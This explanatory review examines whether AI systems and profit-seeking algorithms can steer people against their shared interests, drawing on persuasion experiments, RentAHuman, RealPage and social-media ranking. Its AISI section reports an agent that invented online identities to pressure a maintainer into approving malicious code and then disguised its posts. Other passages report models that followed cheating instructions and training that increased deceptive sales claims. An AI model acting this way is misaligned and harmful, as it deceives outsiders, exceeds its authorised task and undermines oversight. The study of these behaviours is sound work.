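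People can also lose money by believing a persuader. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and had either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet try to influence them by chat. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, and human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they promoted. People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62 percent with a human and 55 percent with the AI. An early version of DeepSeek v3 also misled people more often than humans did. Both models are old, so current ones may well be more persuasive.

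*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) is the most extensive study specifically of manipulation. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, and covered public policy, investments and food supplements. Some people talked to a version of Google's model Gemini 3 Pro that was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Others talked to a version that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A third group read cards that presented one side of the question.

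Both versions of the AI changed beliefs about public policy and investments more than the cards did, but they changed behaviour less consistently. In the investment experiments, more people staked a bonus on their chosen strategy after talking to the AI. For public policy, more people agreed to sign a petition, but the AI made no significant difference to donations. In the health experiments, changes in belief differed significantly between the groups, but spending on a supplement and requests to consult a health adviser did not. The health result is mildly reassuring about people's biological interests. However, the investments, donations and supplements were all fictitious, which participants learned afterwards.

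Telling the AI to manipulate people also added little to its influence. The manipulative version strengthened people's existing beliefs about investments more than the other version did, but the two did not differ significantly on the other investment measures or on the public policy measures. Using manipulative techniques more often did not reliably make the AI more successful. If that holds elsewhere, a principal could forbid its AI to lie and lose little influence, and a legal ban on manipulation would leave much of the problem unsolved.

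*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that comparisons between AI and human persuaders vary widely, largely because of context, so these results don't show that AI is always more persuasive than people. The context was particularly favourable for Hackenburg's AI because people had agreed to spend about ten minutes reading its messages, whereas a household can throw away the bottling company's letter.

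### Does an AI give people moral cover?

To persuade people to act selfishly, an AI may only need to give them an excuse, without changing their minds about the facts. Many people turn down money because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest or greedy, and an excuse may let them take it without seeing themselves that way.

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024) tested whether advice from an AI changes how honestly people behave. They gave people advice written by an AI or a human before a task in which lying paid more than telling the truth. Advice that encouraged lying made people lie more, but advice that encouraged honesty did not make them more honest. The results were the same whether the advice came from an AI or a human, and whether or not people knew which. The pattern resembles the one in the flood game, perhaps for a related reason: encouragement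 to lie gives people a justification for taking money they already want, while encouragement to be honest asks them to give it up.

People can also have an AI act dishonestly for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. When people reported ten rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. Others had a simple computer program report the rolls, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it.

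| How people reported their rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for what the program should report | 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Someone who writes a rule to report every die roll as a six must know that it is a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say how the program should earn the extra money. The table exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and a person who moved it a single notch counted as a partial cheat. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues looked at the size of the reported rolls instead.

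A household that would be ashamed to falsify its own meter readings might in the same way tell an AI agent to get the best price for its water and not ask how. If each household gave its own agent a vague instruction like this, the agents could harm the village even though no outsider wanted the wells to run dry and nobody had decided to cheat the others.

In later experiments, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for AI models such as GPT-4. In the die-roll task, they did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. But human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95 percent of these instructions in the die-roll task and about 60 percent in a tax task, where cheating took money from the Red Cross.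 Ending the instructions with an explicit ban on misreporting reduced cheating the most, while general reminders about honesty worked much less well on most models.

An honest clerk might refuse to send false readings, and a village loses that safeguard when households use AI agents instead of human ones. However, the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and developers can train later ones to refuse more often.

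Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people more cooperative in a threshold game similar to the flood game. One possible reason is that someone who sets an agent's behaviour in advance can't react in anger to every disappointing round. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people were no less generous when a partner had handed a decision to an AI than when the AI had taken it over at random. How people give instructions may therefore matter more than whether a machine carries them out.

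### Orders from a machine

People seem to become more careful when an AI gives the orders. In four experiments with about 1,700 people, reported in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024), participants were consistently less willing to follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor than from a human one, partly because they attributed less of a mind to the AI. The computer that made offers in Landeo and Spier's exclusion game also did worse than human sellers.

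This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that people accept dishonest advice from an AI as readily as from a human. Someone who takes the advice keeps the profit and may not care who supplied the excuse. An employee who follows an unethical order does wrong for the supervisor's benefit, and may feel less loyalty to a program than to a person. If so, someone who wants others to act dishonestly will lose little by using an AI when those people keep the gains, but will want a human to pass on the instructions when relying on authority.

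An AI could also conceal that it is an AI, as AI employers on RentAHuman already can. Hackenburg's participants did not know what they were talking to. Requiring AI systems to identify themselves would prevent this. It would help most against AI supervisors, and perhaps hardly at all against AI advisers, since knowing the source made no difference in Leib's experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive.

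### How long the persuasion has to last

The effects of the conversations in these experiments mostly wore off within months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. About four and a half months after the conversations on charity, the AI no longer had a detectable effect on what people did with a new £1 bonus. Among people who answered the political questions again, typically about ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

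That hardly matters for a single decision. A voter has to believe the AI only until the vote, and a customer only until the contract is signed. But the village's households can stop pumping whenever they change their minds, so the bottling company's AI agent would have to keep talking to them for several summers. The company could afford this because each conversation costs so little, but repeated conversations would give people a chance to catch the agent lying.

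In Liu's quiz, Claude's advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. Its influence weakened when it argued for wrong answers but not significantly when it argued for right ones. After people saw through an attempt by Claude to mislead them, the share of its suggestions they followed fell from 73 to 61 percent. Catching a human persuader made almost no difference. An AI trying to influence people over a long period would therefore do better to avoid claims they can check. For example, a household can measure the water in its own well but can't easily find out whether its neighbours intend to sell, and a rumour that they do may be enough to make it sell too.

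The stakes in these experiments were also tiny, from a few cents for a die roll to a pound or two in bonuses. People who might lose their water supply would have more reason to think carefully and ask others for advice, but they would also face larger temptations, so it isn't obvious which way higher stakes would shift the results. Participants in the flood game and the charity experiment also heard no opposing arguments. In a real village, a neighbour worried about the wells could go door to door to warn people, and an AI system working for the village council could answer the company's arguments as fast as the company's agent produced them.

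## Are AI systems already paying people, and for what?

AI agents can already hire and pay people, mainly through the marketplace RentAHuman. Most of the jobs are small, and a person or a company usually sets the goal. Some of the jobs harm outsiders, and in one safety test an AI agent pressed a stranger to approve harmful code. No AI in these cases paid the members of a group to bring about a result that nearly all of them reject.

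### How a job works

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened the website RentAHuman on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. People who want work list their skills, location and hourly rate. AI agents can search these profiles and post jobs by connecting directly to the site's software, and people can do the same through its web pages.

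RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* (December 2026 version) describes how hiring works on the site. The requester specifies the task, the location, and the proof the worker must send back. People apply, and the requester picks one or lets an AI agent pick. The worker does the job and sends the proof. Once the requester approves it, the site releases the payment from escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds the money until then. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported that workers received stablecoins when the site opened. These are cryptocurrencies that follow the value of an ordinary currency, and an agent can send them without a bank account.

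Escrow gives workers some reason to trust an unknown requester. Without it, their distrust would be a serious obstacle for an AI acting alone. But escrow protects only workers whom the requester has accepted. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar tried out a harmless job that asked people to follow an Instagram page. One of the two applied, followed the page and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application, so it gained a follower without paying.

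### Many applicants and few jobs

RentAHuman had about 1,000 registered workers a day or two after it opened. By July the company counted 776,000, a figure that JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) repeats. In December its home page advertised more than 787,000 profiles. The company does not publish the number of completed jobs on that page.

The best figures on completed work come from Mehta and Deshkumar, who downloaded the 303 listings that were public on 20 February 2026. Many were for several workers, so together they offered 12,049 places, of which workers had filled 295, or 2.4 percent. The paper also reports that 97.4 percent of the listings were at least partly filled, but this appears to be an error from dividing the 295 filled places by the 303 listings. One of its tables gives the share of filled places as only 0.8 percent. The paper also gives two totals for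 applications, about 51,000 and about 30,000. With either total, people sent at least 100 applications for every filled place.

Even a listing marked "completed" may not mean that somebody did the work. Requesters had closed 37 listings as completed, and 35 of them recorded no filled places.

Other early accounts are similar. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* reports that within a week, people looking for work had overrun the board meant for agents' job offers. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered his services for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. An agent called Adi did offer him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then an email, which put him off. Agents can repeat an offer with almost no effort,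 but doing so can drive away the people they are trying to recruit.

A principal on this marketplace would therefore have no trouble finding applicants. There is much less evidence that agents can manage large numbers of people until a job is finished, because so few of the jobs seem to have been completed.

### Who is doing the hiring?

Of the 303 listings, 99 came through programmatic channels, meaning that software submitted them directly instead of a person filling in a web page. These were not necessarily posted by an autonomous AI, because a person can write a short program that posts jobs, or approve each step that an AI agent takes. The count may also miss some automated listings, because a program can operate a web browser, which makes its listings look like a person's. Mehta and Deshkumar call 99 a lower bound, which is reasonable for automated posting, but the number posted by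 autonomous AI could be higher or lower.

Some listings show signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Other listings told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the requester's computer, which suggests that software wrote the instructions and nobody checked them. But these signs don't show whether a person or the software chose the goal. One account offered $90 for a designer to draw up a robot shell. The listing included exact dimensions and the words "I need a body." An agent may have written that by itself, or its owner may have written it as a joke.

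A later study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), used the labels that the site attaches to requesters. It started with 981 listings collected on 31 May 2026, all but one of them from RentAHuman. About a fifth were advertisements or other posts that offered no task. Of the remaining 779, 676 were labelled as human, 72 as an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". Users or the platform choose these labels, and outsiders cannot check them. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including all 99 programmatic ones. So the fall from 33 percent programmatic listings to 9 percent with an agent label doesn't show that agents left the site, because the two studies measured different things.

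According to *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), Liteplo himself says that most listings come from people who run or use agents. In October 2026, somebody earned $70 by standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." The employer was an artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to try out the site. When an agent does the hiring, it usually works for a company or a developer, according to JURIST. Nearly all the known employers on RentAHuman resemble the bottling company in the village example, whose managers know what they want. There is little sign of an AI that hires people for a goal of its own.

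### What people do for twenty-five dollars

The median price in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings paid less than $10. Much of the work was ordinary. For example, an automated system paid people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours, and an account named after a programming tool hired people for software tasks.

The researchers also found six kinds of abuse: account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about people and places, faking popularity on social media, getting around login checks, and misusing referral bonuses. Their definition is broad enough to include a request to photograph a glacier and another to meet someone outside a venue in Barcelona with a cold soft drink. Their counts for the six kinds add up to only 35 listings, although they treat 51 as abusive when they test their defences. Even 51 would be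 17 percent of the sample, compared with the roughly 30 percent that earlier researchers found on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where people hire people. The two studies may define abuse differently, but these figures give no reason to think that AI employers attract more abuse than human ones.

The dubious jobs still attracted applicants. A listing that sought someone to impersonate another person at work drew 72 applications, and one for help with login codes drew 79, compared with a median of 29. The applicants did not necessarily do the work, and some may not have understood what the job was for. According to Pérez Colomé, someone in Porto accepted €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and film it, without being told why.

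Most of this abuse harms outsiders, such as the companies and people whom the workers help to deceive. Fake popularity comes a little closer to a social dilemma. One campaign offered 500 people $1 each to follow an account. Each of them gains a dollar, but follower counts become slightly less reliable for everyone who uses them to judge accounts, including those 500 people. The harm from one campaign is tiny, though, and no one has shown that the workers would mind.

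Mehta and Deshkumar then tested whether simple screening could catch the abuse. They wrote seven rules that look for suspicious keywords or unusual combinations of numbers and prices, and applied them to all 303 listings. The rules flagged 52, of which only one was harmless. This result is optimistic because the researchers wrote the rules after classifying the same listings by hand. They also re-examined two borderline listings because the rules had flagged them, and then counted both as abusive. The test shows that the early abuse was crude and unfiltered, but not how well the rules would work on new listings. A requester could escape several of them by choosing different words.

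One rule flags listings that offer many places at a low price. On its own, it flagged 35 listings, 34 of them abusive. Of the seven rules, it is the most relevant to schemes that steer a group, because it detects mass recruitment rather than harmful-sounding tasks. An offer to buy water from 500 households for a small sum each might trigger it, even if the wording were innocent. The buyer could avoid the rule by splitting the offer into many small listings.

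### What workers have to reveal

Workers on RentAHuman must supply a record of what they did in order to be paid, and an outsider needs that record to know what they did. In YeckehZaare's study, two people independently read every listing and noted what it required, and a third settled their disagreements. Of the 779 jobs, 49 percent required physical-world work, 37 percent required photographs, 31 percent required proof of identity, and 24 percent required the use of a personal account. About 19 percent involved repeated checks or availability on separate occasions.

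The study scores each listing from 0 to 5, with higher scores for more requests or more revealing ones. More than half the listings scored 4 or 5. The researcher chose the weights without input from workers, so the separate requirements are more informative than the score. The table compares listings by the requester's label.

| What the listing requires | Agent or bot label (72 listings) | Human label (676 listings) |
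|---|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photographs | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated checks | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Proof of location | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| At least one of physical action, repeated checks or proof of location | 75.0% | 55.3% |
| A score of 4 or 5 | 58.3% | 55.9% |

YeckehZaare treats the difference between 75.0 and 55.3 percent only as a hypothesis, having chosen that comparison after seeing the data. The 72 listings also came from only 20 requester names, one of which posted half of them. Without that name, repeated checks were less common under the agent label than under the human one. Much of the difference may reflect the type of job, since field research made up 42 percent of the agent-labelled listings and 8 percent of the others. Without field research, the difference is small enough that chance could explain it. Even a real difference would hardly be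 sinister, because a program that cannot visit a shop has to ask somebody to go there and take a picture.

These requests don't show what workers handed over, and requesters had already cancelled about half of the jobs. Still, they show that a distant principal can buy evidence of an action along with the action itself. A requester who collects identity papers and account details could also later use them against the worker.

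### Shops, robots and a joke currency

AI systems have so far run businesses only in small experiments, though running a business might seem to give an AI more power over people than buying a single errand. RentAHuman's launch text on the site of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, mentions an "AI-managed laundromat" meant to teach the company how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures. It gives no figures for staff, wages or profit. In 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic set the goal of making a profit, and a partner firm, Andon Labs, charged by the hour for the people who restocked the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the AI into giving them discounts. The model was an early one by current standards, but the case shows that people who deal with an AI running a business can also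 steer it. Neither business is known to have harmed a collective interest.

The same launch text describes work that is closer to the village's problem. Agents pay people to record themselves doing household chores, and robotics companies use the recordings to train machines. The companies set the goal and pay for the data. A cleaner who sells a recording keeps the whole fee, while any loss of work to robots would fall on cleaners in general. Her refusal alone would not delay the robots. It is unknown whether cleaners will be worse off as a result, or whether they would vote to stop the practice. RentAHuman expects AI to create more work for people, but it has an obvious interest in that forecast.

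Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey set up on the social network X in 2024, moved far more money without hiring anybody. In October of that year, someone unconnected with Ayrey created a cryptocurrency named after one of the bot's running jokes, and the bot endorsed it. Within weeks, the coins' total market value exceeded a billion dollars, though most of that value later disappeared. The bot's posts drew attention to the coin, and people who already held it then promoted it out of self-interest, because they gained when others bought it.

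Nobody seems to have planned this result. Ayrey supervised the bot, a stranger made the coin, and the buyers supplied the money. The coin produced nothing, so early sellers' profits came from late buyers, and after trading fees the buyers as a group lost money. But the early sellers did well and had no reason to wish it had never happened, so this was not an outcome that nearly everyone in the group rejected. It is also unclear how much the AI contributed, since other joke currencies have risen and collapsed in the same way without an AI.

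### A maintainer who refused

The clearest evidence on whether an AI agent will try to influence people without being asked comes from a security test that involved no payments. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave AI agents a puzzle that involved finding protected data in a simulated computer network. It ran the test 122 times with seven models, giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

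In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several online identities to press one of them into approving the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." The maintainer refused to approve the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

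The researchers gave the agent the goal of solving the puzzle, but nobody told it to deceive people or forbade it to. If the maintainer had given in, the software's users would have suffered, so the agent was pressing one person to harm others rather than getting a group to act against its own interests. The invented identities could still help with the latter, because a reviewer may feel alone in objecting to a change that several strangers support.

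Nine of the ten runs with at least one unauthorised action involved Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, so roughly a fifth of its runs included such an action. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes two follow-up analyses from October 2026. Anthropic restarted the agent from a point partway through the run, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. The 83 percent measures what the model does after reaching that point, so it is little evidence of how often the model would get there. AISI found that Mythos 5 often carried on even when told that its target was a real person with no part in the test, and often acknowledged the risk of harm. In its reasoning, it also frequently treated real targets as simulated.

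The conditions made such behaviour more likely. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the puzzle by the intended route, although the agent sometimes behaved this way without that mistake. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The large gap between models suggests that developers' training choices affect the behaviour a good deal.

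Even so, the case shows that an AI agent can try to deceive people without having a harmful goal of its own. This agent did so after hitting an obstacle in an ordinary assignment. AISI reports no offer of money to anyone, so it is unclear whether an agent with a budget would have tried bribery instead. The deception failed because one reviewer was careful. AISI found that in several of the other cases, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and an agent that can approach one project after another has to find only one careless reviewer to succeed.

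## Do profit-seeking algorithms already have this effect without anyone intending it?

Some real algorithms resemble the program that drains an aquifer because its target doesn't account for the aquifer. Companies have built algorithms to raise engagement, rents or sales, and people who followed the incentives these created have harmed others. Social media comes closest to steering people against their collective interest, because some people who responded to its rewards disliked the overall result. In the other cases, the people who responded mostly gained at the expense of outsiders, someone wanted the effect, or the evidence comes from simulations.

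### Thirty points for an argument

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts, saying it wanted to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) describes the change based on internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. The more points Facebook expected a post to collect, the more people saw it.

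Suppose 200 people like a post about a new playground, while a post calling the mayor a crook gets 20 likes and 15 long comments. At one point per like and 30 per long comment, and leaving aside Facebook's further adjustments, the playground post scores 200 and the post about the mayor scores 470. The formula favours anger only indirectly, because people write long comments when they disagree.

Political parties in Europe told Facebook's researchers that they had responded to the change by attacking their opponents more. One Polish party's team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 percent. According to the documents, many parties, including some that had become more negative themselves, worried about the long-term effects on democracy. They were in a social dilemma. If only one party stayed polite, it would lose readers to its rivals, but once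 every party turned negative, none had an advantage. The parties' accounts are not strong evidence, though, because blaming Facebook gave them an excuse for their own attacks.

Publishers also earn more from advertising when more people see their posts. X, formerly Twitter, began sharing advertising revenue with some users in 2023, and since late 2024 it has based these payments on engagement from paying subscribers. Creators can earn them with cheerful posts, but also with posts that provoke subscribers into replying.

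Ordinary users also respond to such rewards, though not very strongly. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, used software to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Those who received more likes and shares for outraged tweets expressed more outrage later. When someone's outrage received twice the usual number of likes and shares, their statistical model predicted only about 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. In two experiments with 240 people, approval also encouraged outrage, which makes it more likely that the feedback caused the change on Twitter. Other users gave the likes, but the ranking affects how many people see a post and can like it.

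In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of Twitter's ranking. In early 2023, they asked 806 users about tweets that the ranking had chosen for them and about the newest tweets from accounts they followed. Among the political tweets, 62 percent of the ranked ones expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the newest ones, and 46 percent attacked the other political side, compared with 38 percent. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but not the political ones, which left them with a worse opinion of the other side. When the researchers reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but users also saw less from their political opponents.

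Readers are therefore both victims and contributors. Someone who replies to an infuriating post gets the satisfaction of replying, but the reply helps spread the post to others who would rather not see it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports a wider trap of this kind among American college students. On average, students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed on it, but would have paid about $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. These figures measure the appeal of the whole platform, not of its ranking, but they show that people can use a product every day that they would rather nobody used.

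Nobody at Facebook seems to have wanted angrier politics when the company changed its formula. Its researchers then warned about the effects, but Hagey and Horwitz report that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, resisted some proposed fixes because he feared they would reduce engagement. So by then the company knew about the harm and partly accepted it.

### Landlords who take the same advice

RealPage, a company in Texas, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Until recently, the software used confidential data from competing landlords. To see why that matters, suppose two landlords each own 100 similar apartments and can charge either $2,000 or $1,900 a month. The table shows one landlord's monthly income, based on invented occupancy figures.

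| The other landlord charges | Income from charging $2,000 | Income from charging $1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $180,000 (90 let) | $186,200 (98 let) |
| $1,900 | $166,000 (83 let) | $174,800 (92 let) |

Suppose two landlords can each charge $1,900 or $2,000 in rent. Each earns more by charging $1,900, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if they both charged $2,000 than if they both charged $1,900. Competition is therefore a social dilemma for the landlords, and renters benefit because the landlords fail to solve it. A program that maximised the landlords' combined income would recommend $2,000 to both.

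Each landlord would still gain $6,200 a month by ignoring that advice. According to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), which draws on the US government's complaint against RealPage, the company discouraged this by pressing clients to let the software accept its own recommendations automatically. Anyone who wanted to reject a recommendation had to give a business reason separately for each floor plan. That person is often a manager, not the owner. If her bonus were 1 percent of rental income, undercutting would earn her $62 a month, which may not be worth the paperwork. Managers reportedly accepted 80 to 90 percent of recommendations.

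RealPage seems to have understood the landlords' dilemma. In a lawsuit, the Kentucky Attorney General quotes one of its vice presidents as saying that "there is greater good in everybody succeeding" than in competing in a way that holds the whole industry down. RealPage was selling landlords higher income, but an individual landlord may have wanted only a good forecast of what tenants would pay.

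### What the software did to rents

The most careful evidence on rents comes from *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026), a study of apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim tested whether the software helps landlords react faster to the market, and whether it recommends the rents that suit its users as a group.

They found clear signs of faster reactions. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used such software charged less than similar landlords who didn't and filled more of their apartments. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and left more apartments empty.

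Coordination was harder to detect. In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Rising local costs could explain both, though faster reactions alone could not. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. They used this to calculate what landlords would charge if each maximised their own profit, or if all users of a program maximised their joint profit. The observed rents fitted joint profit maximisation better than individual profit maximisation among users of the same program, but not across users of the two competing programs.

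They put the difference at $25 a month for each of 4.2 million apartments, which comes to about $1.3 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. Slides by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) give $53 a month. The White House economists estimated $70 a month, or 4 percent of rent, and a total of $3.8 billion for 2023. Their method assumed, without testing, that landlords were coordinating. They considered the total too low because other landlords can also charge more when RealPage's clients do.

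Calder-Wang and Kim say they did not detect an act of coordination. They had no access to the algorithm, and the fact that rents fit a model of joint profit maximization doesn't show how landlords arrived at those rents. Shared information can change prices without collusion. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a method to separate the two effects. Other economists think the gains from coordination must be small. According to a PYMNTS article, apartment buildings are usually so full that they have little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so the software has little competition to suppress.

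### How the case ended

The US government sued RealPage in August 2024 and settled in November 2025, before trial. Under the terms the Justice Department announced, the software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it calculates rents, and RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases, and accept a court-appointed monitor. Newsday reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

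So no court has ruled on whether RealPage broke the law. The settlement also may not end the coordination. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) asked the department how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules for its clients. Several states are still pursuing their own claims. They argue that the federal deal leaves those claims intact, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

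In October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to landlords' settlements with renters, worth about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). That is less than a third of the estimated national cost for one year, even at $25 per apartment.

The case fits the question badly because the landlords gained and the renters, who were outsiders, lost. The people whose choices raised the rents would still be the winners if everyone in a city were counted as a single group, although that group might well vote against the higher rents by a large majority, since renters far outnumber landlords. The software got the landlords to give up a private gain for their common benefit, which is the opposite of what the water buyer does to the village.

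### A prompt in the doctor's office

Practice Fusion supplied medical records software that also showed doctors alerts suggesting what they might do for a patient. According to the US Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations* (2020), the company sold drug makers influence over these alerts. The drug makers helped choose the medical guidelines behind an alert and the patients who would trigger it, and sometimes wrote the text. An opioid company, which Reuters identified as Purdue Pharma, paid nearly $1 million for an alert meant to increase prescriptions of long-acting opioids.

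The drug company paid Practice Fusion to show the alert, but the doctors received nothing for prescribing opioids. The company influenced them only by changing what they believed. For years they had used the software for free, because advertising paid for it, and they had reason to regard the alerts as neutral medical advice that saved them time. Their patients, who took the drugs and risked addiction, had no part in the deal.

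The alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019, so each appearance cost the opioid company less than half a cent. Bribing the same doctors one by one would have cost far more, and many of them would have refused. According to court documents, doctors who saw the alert prescribed long-acting opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. But the alert wasn't shown at random, and doctors who saw it more often may have had more patients in pain. Practice Fusion admitted to taking kickbacks, but it is much less certain how many people the deal harmed.

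This case shows the clearest harm to people's biological interests, but it was not an accident. The drug company wanted more prescriptions, even if it did not want more addiction. The doctors were misled, like villagers who have read a false report on the water table. They were not in a social dilemma, since none of them gained by prescribing a drug that the patient didn't need.

### Language models that compete for customers

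A company could also train a language model to win customers without ever telling it to deceive them. El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of such training in *Moloch's Bargain*, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. (Moloch is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for competition in which everyone sacrifices something they value and nobody gets ahead.)

In the sales test, a model wrote two pitches for each product from its Amazon description. Twenty simulated customers, each with their own biography and all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on the pitches and chose one. One training method taught the model to write more like the winning pitches. The other also taught it to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou then compared the trained model's pitches for 1,024 new products with the untrained model's, and GPT-4o checked both for claims that the product description didn't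 support. They did the same with campaign statements for simulated voters and with social media posts about news articles for simulated readers.

The table shows the results of the second training method. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the training made no difference.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Texts with false or misleading claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
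| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six comparisons, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. Populist language also increased in the campaign statements.

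Most of the changes are small. Llama's sales pitches included about three more misleading texts per thousand after training, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. The tripling of false claims in Qwen's social media posts is much harder to dismiss, but Llama's posts became more accurate with the same training. The paper's summary sets a 6.3 percent gain in sales beside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3 percent is also the number of percentage points by which the model beat an even split, not a gain in sales in the ordinary sense.

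The simulated audiences are a more serious limitation. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, training still increased misleading sales pitches and populism on average, but not false claims in the election task. They also showed pairs of pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models to real people, who chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, so the gain in appeal carried over to humans. Nobody has tested whether the deception would be profitable in a real market, where customers can read reviews and return products that don't match their descriptions.

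If such training would be profitable, sellers could face a social dilemma. A seller who trains its model might win 56 of every 100 customers from a rival who doesn't. If the rival also trains its model, each wins about 50, both have paid for the training, and their customers read more false claims. El and Zou's results are consistent with this: when they set the two kinds of trained model against each other, neither won more than about 54 percent of the time. Nearly everyone in such a market, including sellers, would prefer that nobody trained their models this way, so this case would fit the question better than RealPage or Practice Fusion. It is also the only one of the four cases not observed outside an experiment.

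### Would it have happened anyway?

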